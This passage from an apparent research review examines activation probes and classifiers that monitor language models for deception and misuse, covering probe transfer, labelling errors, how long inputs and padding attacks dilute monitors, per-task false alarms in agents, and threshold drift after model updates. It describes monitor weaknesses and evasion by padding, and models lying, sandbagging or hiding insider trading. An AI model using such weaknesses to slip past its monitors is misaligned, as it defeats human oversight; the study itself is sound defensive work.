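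Probes transfer better to tests that resemble their training set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) used Apollo's instruction-pair recipe on the same small Llama model. Four of the paper's five probes scored above 0.95 on AI Liar, where the honest and deceptive answers use identical words and only the background information differs. The training pairs have the same structure. On role-play, where the answers themselves differ, the best probe reached 0.706.

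The choice of tokens also changed the results. Across both test sets, averaging a logistic regression probe over the reply gave an AUROC of 0.722, while reading only the last token gave 0.571. But Bajwa and Poesio found that last-token probes did better for sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim. The replies in their study followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging diluted the difference.

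Most training data for deception probes comes from models instructed to deceive, whereas a deployed model would deceive unprompted. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception, and it had to be trained on the last token of the prompt and then applied to the response. When probes trained on instructed responses also had to identify the type of deception, they correctly classified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Some of the errors may be confusion between the two types, and an alarm would still catch those cases.

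Good transfer between topics can be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one topic, such as geography, perfectly separated lies from honest answers on every other topic tested, including science and history. But all the lies shared a template, which the probes may have learned to recognise. Changing the writing style can expose this problem. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for Gemma 3 models reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style changed.

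A probe can also rank cases backwards. The standard probe of Natarajan and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. In one example, a model speaking for Boeing truthfully admits a problem with the 737 MAX, and the probe flags the admission as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to a model departing from what its role calls for. Reversing the probe's sign would raise the AUROC to 0.626 on this set, but the probe would then rank cases backwards on the sets it now ranks correctly.

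These transfer studies mostly report AUROC. The table converts some of their results to detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, assuming that scores for honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of equal width. *AgentDecept* shows that actual detection rates can be lower than these estimates.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC | Estimated detection at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception (Luikham) | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 | 36% |
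| Role-play (Yoo and Skapars) | Insider trading, easier version | 0.874 | 24% |
| Role-play (Yoo and Skapars) | Insider trading, harder version | 0.706 | 6% |
| Instructed facts (Bajwa and Poesio) | Role-play | 0.706 | 6% |
| Role-play (Yoo and Skapars) | Sandbagging | 0.606 | 3% |
| Instructed facts (Natarajan and colleagues) | MASK, known facts | 0.374 | under 1% |

All rows but the first come from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and Bajwa and Poesio think size explains why their role-play result is so far below Apollo's. Across 31 models, Cooney and colleagues found that the Apollo probe's accuracy on prompted lies tended to rise with capability. It is less clear whether the probe also transfers better to other kinds of deception in more capable models.

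### Varied training and matched probes

The case against deception probes is weaker if the fault lies in narrow training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* supports this explanation. Adding varied styles to the training data restored mean AUROC to 0.979–0.983 on styles the probes had not seen, for both 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models. This recovers most of the lost ranking performance, but under the bell-curve assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 still misses 28% of deceptive cases at a 1% false positive rate.

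Natarajan and colleagues favour a separate probe for each kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the MASK result from 0.374 to 0.697. Across ten test sets, the standard probe averaged 0.689, the best single replacement 0.721, and the best-matched probe for each set 0.797.

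The last average is optimistic because the researchers picked each winning probe after seeing the test results. They therefore also generated test sets for 16 known types of deception. The probe designed for each type beat the standard probe in 12 of the 16 cases, but ranked among the top three in only eight. An operator who knows which deception to expect can gain something by training for it. Still, a probe with the average AUROC of 0.797 would catch about 12% of cases at a 1% false positive rate, which is far from usable for monitoring.

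More varied training data does not always help either. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on the more varied instruction pairs, and its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer whether they had lied, rather than using activation probes. These detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie in the training set but only 0.70–0.75 on other types, and combining more datasets did not close the gap. Training data seems to cover varied wording more easily than new kinds of lie.

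### What counted as deceptive

A detection rate also depends on the labels. The main datasets define deception in quite different ways.

| Dataset | What counted as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Apollo instruction pairs | The start of a true statement, after an instruction to be deceptive |
| AI Liar | An answer that misleads because of facts given in the system prompt |
| Role-play, as used by Yoo and Skapars | A character's answer that GPT-4o judged deceptive, with ambiguous answers removed |
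| Insider trading | Hiding from a manager that a trade relied on inside information |
| Sandbagging | Deliberate underperformance on an evaluation |
| MASK | An answer that contradicts the model's belief or a fact it was given |
| Luikham's sets | Responses to an instruction to deceive, or unprompted fabrications and omissions identified by a language model |
| Fine-tuned models of Cooney and colleagues | Denial of a behaviour that the model acknowledges in its written reasoning |
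| *AgentDecept* | A report that materially misleads the user, judged against the record of what the agent did, whatever its intent |

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that many of these examples involve an attempt to mislead anyone. Given a MASK prompt about a secret service agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote stage directions around its false assurance to the President. The insider-trading test also assigns the model a persona. In such cases, the model may be writing fiction that the user knows is fiction.

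Some datasets label only whether a statement contradicts what the model believes, which avoids the question of intent. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested probes on three such datasets, which use separate neutral prompts to establish the belief. This method works only if those prompts give a stable answer, and one of the datasets excludes two models that did not describe themselves consistently. The prompt used to pressure the model may also change what it believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, so calling its answer a lie is questionable.

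Wrong labels bias the measured false negative rate. If a share q of the cases labelled deceptive are not, and the monitor catches a share t of the real ones and flags a share f of the others, then

measured TPR = (1 − q) · t + q · f

Labelling errors can make a monitor seem to miss many more lies than it does. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the labels in a dataset where models appear to give wrong answers to dangerous questions on purpose. Its labels differed from the originals for 34% of the responses labelled as lies. If the original labels were wrong in all of those cases, a monitor that caught every real lie and flagged 1% of other responses would seem to catch only 66% of lies. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels after a second review.

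The bias can also go the other way. Yoo and Skapars removed ambiguous answers, which probably left cases that are easier to detect than those in live traffic. If a probe responds to role-play in general, it will also flag the mislabelled performances along with the real lies. When t and f are both 95%, the measured detection rate is 95% no matter how many labels are wrong.

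## Do misuse thresholds hold on long inputs and multi-step agent tasks?

A threshold chosen on short prompts often fails on long ones. As the input gets longer, averaging scores over tokens dilutes a short harmful passage more, and taking the maximum score is more likely to produce a false alarm. The same problem affects whole agent tasks, because one task can contain dozens of steps and an alarm at any of them interrupts the work.

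### How an average hides a short passage

Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens that read +4 each, and every other token reads −1. If the request makes up a share s of the input, the mean reading is

mean = 4s − (1 − s) = 5s − 1

The mean is 1.5 in a 100-token prompt, −0.75 in a 1,000-token prompt and −0.9975 in a 100,000-token prompt. A threshold of 0 flags only the 100-token prompt.

Lowering the threshold helps up to a point, but dilution attenuates the difference between harmful and harmless inputs, and with enough padding no threshold can separate them. Harmless inputs read −1 on average, but some texts read higher throughout than others. Suppose the mean readings of harmless inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 at every length. At 1,000 tokens, the harmful input is 2.5 standard deviations above the harmless average, and a threshold re-set to flag 1% of harmless inputs catches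 57% of harmful ones. At 100,000 tokens, the gap is 0.025 standard deviations, and the monitor catches only about 1% of harmful inputs, no better than flagging at random.

An attention probe gives relevant tokens more weight, so the problem appears only on longer inputs. If each harmful token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, 50 harmful tokens receive 89% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.8% in a 900,000-token prompt.

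*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker pads a harmful prompt by appending harmless sentences. Against a monitor that averages over tokens, the attack succeeded 2.5% of the time with two added sentences and 90% with eight. The harm reading fell from 7.86 to −3.8, still far above the average of about −24 for benign prompts. A new threshold of −18, which flagged 1% of benign prompts, caught every padded prompt tested, with up to 256 added sentences.

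The threshold of −18 may not separate harmful from harmless inputs. As the padding grows, the reading levels off near 0, the reading of the added sentences alone, so a harmless prompt with the same padding should also end up above −18 and trigger the alarm. The paper's other remedy, a pooling rule that gives low-scoring tokens almost no weight, kept the reading at 57, above its threshold of 6, however much padding the attacker added.

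Classifiers that read text instead of activations have the same weakness. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid unsafe passages in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 safety classifiers. As the input grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, average detection fell from 76% to 25%, while verdicts on safe inputs changed little. To separate the effect of length from dilution by neutral text, they also filled the long inputs with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution explains most of the loss.

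Checking a long text in segments of 64 to 512 words, and flagging it if any segment looked unsafe, restored much of the lost performance. But this amounts to taking a maximum over segments, so longer texts have more chances of being flagged by mistake.

### How a maximum raises harmless readings

Suppose the tokens of harmless text have independent readings that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a monitor uses the highest reading, a threshold of 3.72 flags 1% of harmless 100-token prompts. A 10,000-token prompt has a hundred times as many chances to cross it, so the share flagged is

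1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

To bring the false alarm rate back to 1% at that length, the threshold must rise to 4.75. If the highest reading in a harmful passage averages 5, with a standard deviation of 1, the share of harmful passages flagged then falls from 90% to 60%. Neighbouring tokens in real text tend to have similar readings, so false alarms should increase more slowly with length than in this example, but they still increase.

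Designers compromise by smoothing the readings before taking the maximum. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a mean-pooled probe did worse than even the smallest dedicated classifier they tested. They attributed its weakness on long inputs to noise drowning out the signal. Their alternative keeps a running average, made up of half the newest token's reading and half the previous average, and uses the highest value it reaches. The two latest tokens make up 75% of that average, and an isolated spike is only halved.

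Averaging over a longer window reduces the effect of a single high reading. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) trains its probe with a 16-token window, in which one reading of 16 among zeros raises the average by only 1. But the window also dilutes any harmful passage shorter than 16 tokens.

### The Gemini misuse probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these pooling rules in January 2026. They tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

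Most of the probes were trained on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts, and tested on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long inputs consisted of coding requests from real users surrounded by the contents of public software repositories. In the attacks, a harmful request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

A single threshold had to work for every test set. The weighted sum of validation errors described earlier used weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the choice of threshold did not depend on how the probe behaved on long inputs, and the rule reduced to minimising 50 · FPR + 5 · FNR. Lowering the threshold reduced this sum only if it caught more than ten additional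 percentage points of attacks for each additional point of false alarms.

The new designs start from an attention probe, which has several "heads", each with its own learned weights and scores. MultiMax replaces the weighted average with the sum of each head's highest token score. The team chose the design with ten-token windows, mentioned earlier, for further experiments. It builds on the maximum of rolling means, which *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced to activation probing. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve a score, produced another design after about 2,500 attempts.

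| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear, maximum of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
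| Attention in ten-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs as well | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The first two probes flagged fewer long ordinary prompts than short ones, so an operator who watched only false alarms would have seen no problem. But both probes missed almost every long attack. Lowering the threshold would probably not have fixed the linear probe, because a 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of such an input.

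The maximum-based probes failed in the opposite direction, by flagging harmless prompts. MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, so its perfect detection rate means little. The number of heads may be part of the cause, because the score sums one maximum per head and each maximum can rise with length. For a probe trained with windows but scored by MultiMax, doubling the heads raised false alarms on long inputs from 1.9% to 6.5%.

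Compared with the linear mean, averaging the probe's scores within ten-token windows and then taking the maximum cut missed long attacks from 99.1% to 3.0%, while raising false alarms on long prompts only from 0.5% to 1.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, missed 6.1% of the long attacks. Passing the probe's uncertain cases to Flash gave a lower overall error than either alone.

Training on long inputs worked about as well as changing the pooling rule, but it took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the training hardware's memory, so they had to be loaded in pieces.

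These results depend heavily on how Kramár and colleagues weighted the errors. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed so many. With the original weight, the windowed probe missed 10.0% of long attacks instead of 3.0%, and the AlphaEvolve design missed 30.3% instead of 4.8%. Some of the change may come from run selection, since they trained each design 100 times and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. Several designs also had overlapping error bars, so the table does not show which of the better ones is best.

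The windowed probe solved the length problem but still missed many attacks of other kinds. It did considerably better than the linear mean on attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, missing 26% rather than 63%. It did only a little better on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, missing 42% rather than 48%.

### From steps to whole tasks

An agent's work consists of many steps, such as reading an email, calling a tool or editing a file. A monitor that scores each step and intervenes at the first alarm is taking a maximum over the steps. If a safe step has a probability p of setting off an alarm, and the steps are independent, a safe task of n steps sets off at least one with probability

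1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% false positive rate per step, ten steps give 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. Five steps give 23%, and twenty give 64%.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent, since they share a topic, a user and much of the same text. Without any assumption about how the steps are related, the task rate lies between p and np, which is between 5% and 50% for ten steps with p = 5%. It is 5% if the same few safe tasks set off an alarm at every step, and 50% if no safe task sets off more than one. The same false positive rate per step can therefore lead to very different numbers of interrupted tasks, and testing more individual steps won't show how many to expect.

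Operators can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole tasks. They record the highest score in each safe task and set the threshold so that only the intended share of those maxima exceeds it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for text that a monitor checks as a model writes it, and counts a false alarm whenever any step of a safe sequence crosses the threshold. In tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, the share of safe sequences flagged stayed close to or below the target. The scores came mainly from separate classifiers, not activation probes, but the calibration works the same way for any score.

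The stricter threshold reduces detection at each step. For a task with ten independent steps, keeping the false-positive rate at 5% per task requires a rate of about 0.5% per step. If harmful steps score, on average, three standard deviations higher than safe ones, this lowers detection at a single harmful step from 91% to 67%. The loss matters most when the harm happens in one step, because an agent that misbehaves at several steps can be caught at any of them.

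Calibration tasks also need to be about as long as the tasks being monitored. A threshold that flags 5% of safe ten-step tasks would flag 19% of safe forty-step tasks if steps were independent. Schirmer and colleagues point out that scores may also change systematically as a sequence goes on. If safe scores tend to rise late in a task, late steps will cause most of the false alarms, and the threshold needed to limit them will be too high for early steps.

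### Alarm rates on four benchmarks

Gao tested in 2026 whether activation monitors meet a false-alarm budget when the operator counts whole cases. The audit covers four prediction problems:

- whether a user's request is high-stakes;
- whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, judged before it starts to answer;
- whether an agent will obey instructions planted in a tool's output (AgentDojo);
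- whether an agent working in a web browser will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench).

For each, Gao compared a monitor that uses only visible information, one that uses activations, and a joint monitor that combines them.

On AgentDojo, a case is ten separate attempts at the same task, not ten steps of one attempt. The test measures the burden on a system that may retry its tasks. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt sets off the monitor, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt does. Some cases contain both kinds of attempt and count toward both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate.

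Gao fixed the thresholds before scoring the test cases and made them strict enough to give 95% confidence that the true false positive rate was within budget. With 100 calibration cases on AgentDojo, the threshold was the second-highest score among safe cases for a 5% budget and the fifth-highest for a 10% budget. The table shows the false positive rate measured on the test cases, followed by the detection rate.

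| Problem | Monitor | AUROC | 5% budget: FPR / TPR | 10% budget: FPR / TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Visible information | 0.940 | 0.3% / 38% | 5.0% / 67% |
| High-stakes requests | Joint | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Refusal | Visible information | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61% | 11.8% / 74% |
| Refusal | Joint | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | Visible information | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5% | 20.0% / 58% |
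| AgentDojo | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| AgentDojo | Joint | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| AgentDojo | Activations, mean over tokens | 0.92 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 11% |

Adding activations clearly helped on the first two problems. At the 5% budget, it raised detection of high-stakes requests by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43) and detection of refusals by 11 points (8 to 14). The gain on high-stakes requests was easier to achieve because the visible-information monitor for that problem used only the wording of the request, while the one for refusals also used forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters.

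Of the 969 refusal test requests, 207 had also appeared in the training data. Without these, the gain at the 5% budget was still 8 points. At the 10% budget, the gains were smaller on both problems, and the interval for high-stakes requests included zero.

Even the joint monitors missed more than a quarter of positive cases when allowed to flag 5% of negative cases. For high-stakes requests, this was partly because the threshold was very high. Gao had only 69 negative calibration cases and had to use the highest score among them as the threshold, so the monitor flagged 0.7% of negative test cases instead of 5%. A lower threshold would have caught more positive cases.

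The AgentDojo results are much worse. The monitor that averaged activations over the request had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The two results differ partly because AUROC compares individual attempts, while the threshold depends on the highest score among all the safe attempts in a case. A few safe attempts with unusually high scores in the calibration data can push the threshold above the score of every unsafe attempt in the test while barely changing AUROC.

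At the 10% false-alarm budget, the other three monitors flagged too many cases with a safe attempt (18.7% to 20.0%). The lowest of these rates was 14 false alarms in 75 cases. Gao calculated that 14 or more would occur only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same population. The monitor that doesn't use activations exceeded the budget by as much as the others, so the likely cause is a difference between the calibration and test cases, not a fault specific to activations.

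The number of attempts per case also changed the results. When Gao counted only one attempt per case and reset the thresholds, the visible-information monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 with all ten attempts. The extra safe attempts may have raised the highest safe score, and therefore the threshold, but the set of unsafe cases also changed.

All these AgentDojo figures come from small samples. Catching 0 of 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, and the 95% interval for the 18.7% false positive rate runs from 11% to 29%. Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 unsafe cases, and so labels the sample insufficient. The experiment also used only one 7-billion-parameter agent model, one layer and one type of attack.

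ST-WebAgentBench produced no usable alarm rates. The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but the 23 negative calibration cases were too few to set a threshold for either budget with the required confidence. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, so Gao does not count its zero false positives as a success. The four problems were not a random sample of deployments, so the audit cannot show how often activation monitors fail in practice.

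## What happens to a fixed threshold when the model is updated?

When a developer compresses, fine-tunes or replaces a model, a frozen probe keeps its weights and threshold but receives activations that differ from those it was trained on. When researchers tested released updates in 2026, the probes mostly still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones about as well as before. The false positive rate at the old threshold was much less stable, and when it changed, it usually rose. The detection rate fell less often, but in one case it fell severely.

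### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models, a Gemma with 2 billion parameters and a Qwen with 7 billion, then applied them unchanged to altered copies of the same models. Three kinds of probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, respectively. A fourth, called refusal-compliance, separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. With five probes per layer, each trained on a different subset of the data, there were 2,520 test cells.

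Some of the copies were quantized, and others were fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The adapters were trained for general instruction following, refusal of unsafe requests or removal of personal information. Duan tested each adapter as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights. In a variant called QLoRA, the adapter is added to a model already quantized to 4 bits.

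Duan set the criteria before the full run. A fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more counted as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 counted as an operational failure. Only probes that started at 0.75 or higher were eligible. A drop of 0.05 is a serious loss if scores follow bell curves of equal width, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 then lowers detection at a 1% false positive rate from 50% to 30%.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
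|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only, other methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA adapter | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging an adapter made almost no difference to which cells failed, so the failures came from the change in the weights, not from how the operator serves them. The percentages rest on fewer independent observations than there are cells, because every row combines many probes and layers from at most two models and a few adapters.

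Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with big drops in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. Some of the adapters had directly retrained how the model handles personal information, which may explain part of the difference. These probes also started with a median AUROC of 0.85, closer to the 0.70 line than the other probes.

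The information usually survived fine-tuning. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cells tested. The old probe was therefore reading along a direction that no longer fitted, which is attenuation, and a new threshold would not fix it. (Duan also repaired probes without new labels by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones.)

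The order of fragility may not hold elsewhere. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, followed Duan's method with the prompts that had given the most stable probes. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, which lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by an average of 0.048 to 0.098. Quantization alone lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.003 on the 7-billion-parameter model but by 0.023 to 0.036 on the 3-billion-parameter one, so quantization may be less safe for small models than Duan's table implies.

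### The false positive rate at the old threshold

Duan recorded how many positive cases the probes caught at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, but not the old threshold's false positive rate on the updated model. Shire and Kim measured that rate using pairs of public models in which one is an update of the other. For each older model, they trained probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and chose the layer with the best AUROC. The probes read activations averaged over tokens, and the threshold flagged 1% of benign prompts. Shire and Kim then ran the same test prompts through the newer model and scored them with the same probe weights, standardisation constants and threshold.

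Sixteen updates, two of them tested on a second dataset as well, gave 18 before-and-after comparisons. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one, and the table shows these eleven. In the other seven, the new rate was between 0.78 and 1.58 times the old one. "Base" models have only learned to continue text, while "Instruct" models were trained further to follow instructions.

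| Update | Dataset | New FPR ÷ old FPR | TPR, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base → Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base → Instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base → Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B, base → Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.4 | 42% → 54% | 0.916 → 0.921 |
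| Llama-3-8B, base → Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 70% → 80% | 0.969 → 0.974 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base → Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.2 | 41% → 54% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base → Instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 3.1 | 38% → 57% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B base → Llama-3.1-8B base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct → Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
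| OLMo-2-7B, base → first stage of instruction training | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct, v0.1 → v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The table gives a ratio of 17.4 rather than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 divisions of the benign prompts. Four of the ten rises are close to the cutoff ratio of 2, which falls within their range across divisions. These are both Llama-3-8B base-to-Instruct rows, the Llama-3.1-8B row and the Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 Instruct update.

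Detection improved in all ten of those cells because harmful readings rose along with benign ones. The Mistral update from v0.1 to v0.2 instead reduced the false positive rate to about a twentieth of its old value and the true positive rate from 0.738 to 0.365. An operator watching the alarm count could easily have mistaken the drop in alarms for an improvement, even though the share of harmful prompts missed had risen from 26% to 64%.

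The false positive rate on ordinary benign prompts can understate how much an update changes the rate on particular kinds of prompt. Shire and Kim also tested 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a public test set. These are harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged these prompts 2.2 times as often, although its false positive rate on WildGuardMix rose by only 17%. For Mistral, a middle-layer probe flagged 5.3% of the XSTest prompts before the update from base to Instruct and 48% after.

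### How a large change in the rate leaves AUROC intact

None of the 18 cells meets Duan's criteria for a stale probe, though all were eligible because every probe started with an AUROC above 0.90. The largest change in either direction was 0.0058, about a ninth of the 0.05 needed for a big drop, and the lowest AUROC after an update was 0.911, far above the 0.70 cutoff. These criteria depend on AUROC, which doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount, even if the shift moves many benign prompts over the old threshold.

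A short calculation shows how far the readings would have to move. On a standard bell curve, 1.01% of cases lie above 2.32 and 15.12% lie above 1.03. If benign readings are normally distributed and keep the same spread, the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% therefore equals a shift of

2.32 − 1.03 ≈ 1.3 standard deviations

Detection of harmful readings rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, and the same calculation gives a shift of 1.1 of their own standard deviations. The two groups moved by similar amounts, so AUROC hardly changed.

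In the Mistral update that lost detection, the false positive rate fell from 1% to 0.055%, which corresponds to a downward shift of 0.94 standard deviations. The fall in detection corresponds to a shift of 0.98 standard deviations. On these assumptions, the probe still separated the two groups about as well as before, and it missed cases because the threshold was now too high. These figures are approximate because real scores are not exactly normal and an update can change their spread.

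With a looser threshold, the false positive rate grows by a smaller ratio after an update, but the readings are no more stable. If benign readings rise by 0.3 standard deviations, a 1% false positive rate more than doubles to 2.1%, while a 5% rate rises to 8.9%, which is less than double but adds more false alarms. At a 5% target, Shire and Kim found that the rate at least doubled in five cells instead of ten. The Mistral update that lost detection still reduced detection to about a ninth of its previous level.

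Shire and Kim's small changes in AUROC are hard to reconcile with Duan's large ones. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Duan pooled six layers, whereas Shire and Kim's main results come from the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers, they saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. But when they fine-tuned a model with LoRA themselves, the median fall at the best layer was 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA cells. The studies used different models, prompts and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim do not explain the difference.

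### The kind of update and the prompt format

Eight of the ten rises occurred among the nine cells where the update starts from a base model and both versions receive plain text. The other nine cells mostly involve updates to models that already follow instructions, and only three rates there doubled or halved. The two groups also differ in format, so Shire and Kim do not conclude that base models are riskier starting points for a probe, though they might be. In the first group, they gave Instruct models plain text without the markers that normally surround a user's message, while in the second they used each Instruct model's own format. They also chose only the second group by a rule fixed in advance.

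Other evidence does suggest that the kind of update matters. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission, *The Base Case*, which followed probes through the training stages of two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. The threshold for a 5% false positive rate drifted while the probes' rankings held steady, and it drifted less when the starting model had already had instruction training. A second submission, *Fighting the Drift*, found that most of the gap between a frozen probe and a retrained one appeared after the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers. The OLMo-2 results fit this pattern, since the false positive rate rose almost sixfold at that stage and by only 5–6% at each of the next two.

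In three of the second group's updates, the prompt format changed along with the weights. The OLMo-2 stage just mentioned switched from plain-text prompts to a chat format, and the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 Instruct added a default system message. The third was the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 Instruct. An operator faces both changes at once anyway, but the measurements can't show which one moved the readings.

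The way a monitor pools tokens can even change whether an update makes it too sensitive or not sensitive enough. When Shire and Kim read only the last position of the formatted prompt, the false positive rate fell by at least half in the Llama and Qwen updates, and the OLMo-2 rate stayed within a factor of two. The layer and regularization also changed, so pooling may not be the only cause. Still, this comparison weakens any inference from the main results that updates usually make monitors too sensitive. Those results include only one case of lost detection, too few to estimate how often it happens. All the models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and large commercial models could behave differently.

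### Predicting the rate from the mean and spread

Shire and Kim tested whether changes in just two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the benign readings, could account for the new false positive rates. Their two-moment model takes each benign prompt's old reading x and computes a new one:

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The predicted false positive rate is the share of the computed readings that reach the old threshold. The formula shifts and rescales the old distribution but keeps its shape, including any unusually high scores.

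A change in the spread of readings can matter as much as a shift in their average. In the earlier example with a threshold of 2.33, adding 0.5 to every reading raised the false positive rate from 1% to 3.4%. If an update also raises the standard deviation of benign readings from 1 to 1.4, an old reading of 2 becomes 0.5 + 2 × 1.4 = 3.3, and the false positive rate rises to 9.6%.

Shire and Kim developed the model on the first group of updates, then recorded their predictions for the second group before computing any of its test scores. They counted a prediction as successful if the predicted change in the rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change. The table includes results from several layers of each model. "Moved" means the real rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5.

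| Cells | Number | Mean and spread: within a factor of 1.5 | Mean alone: within a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, moved | 120 | 85.8% | 26.7% |
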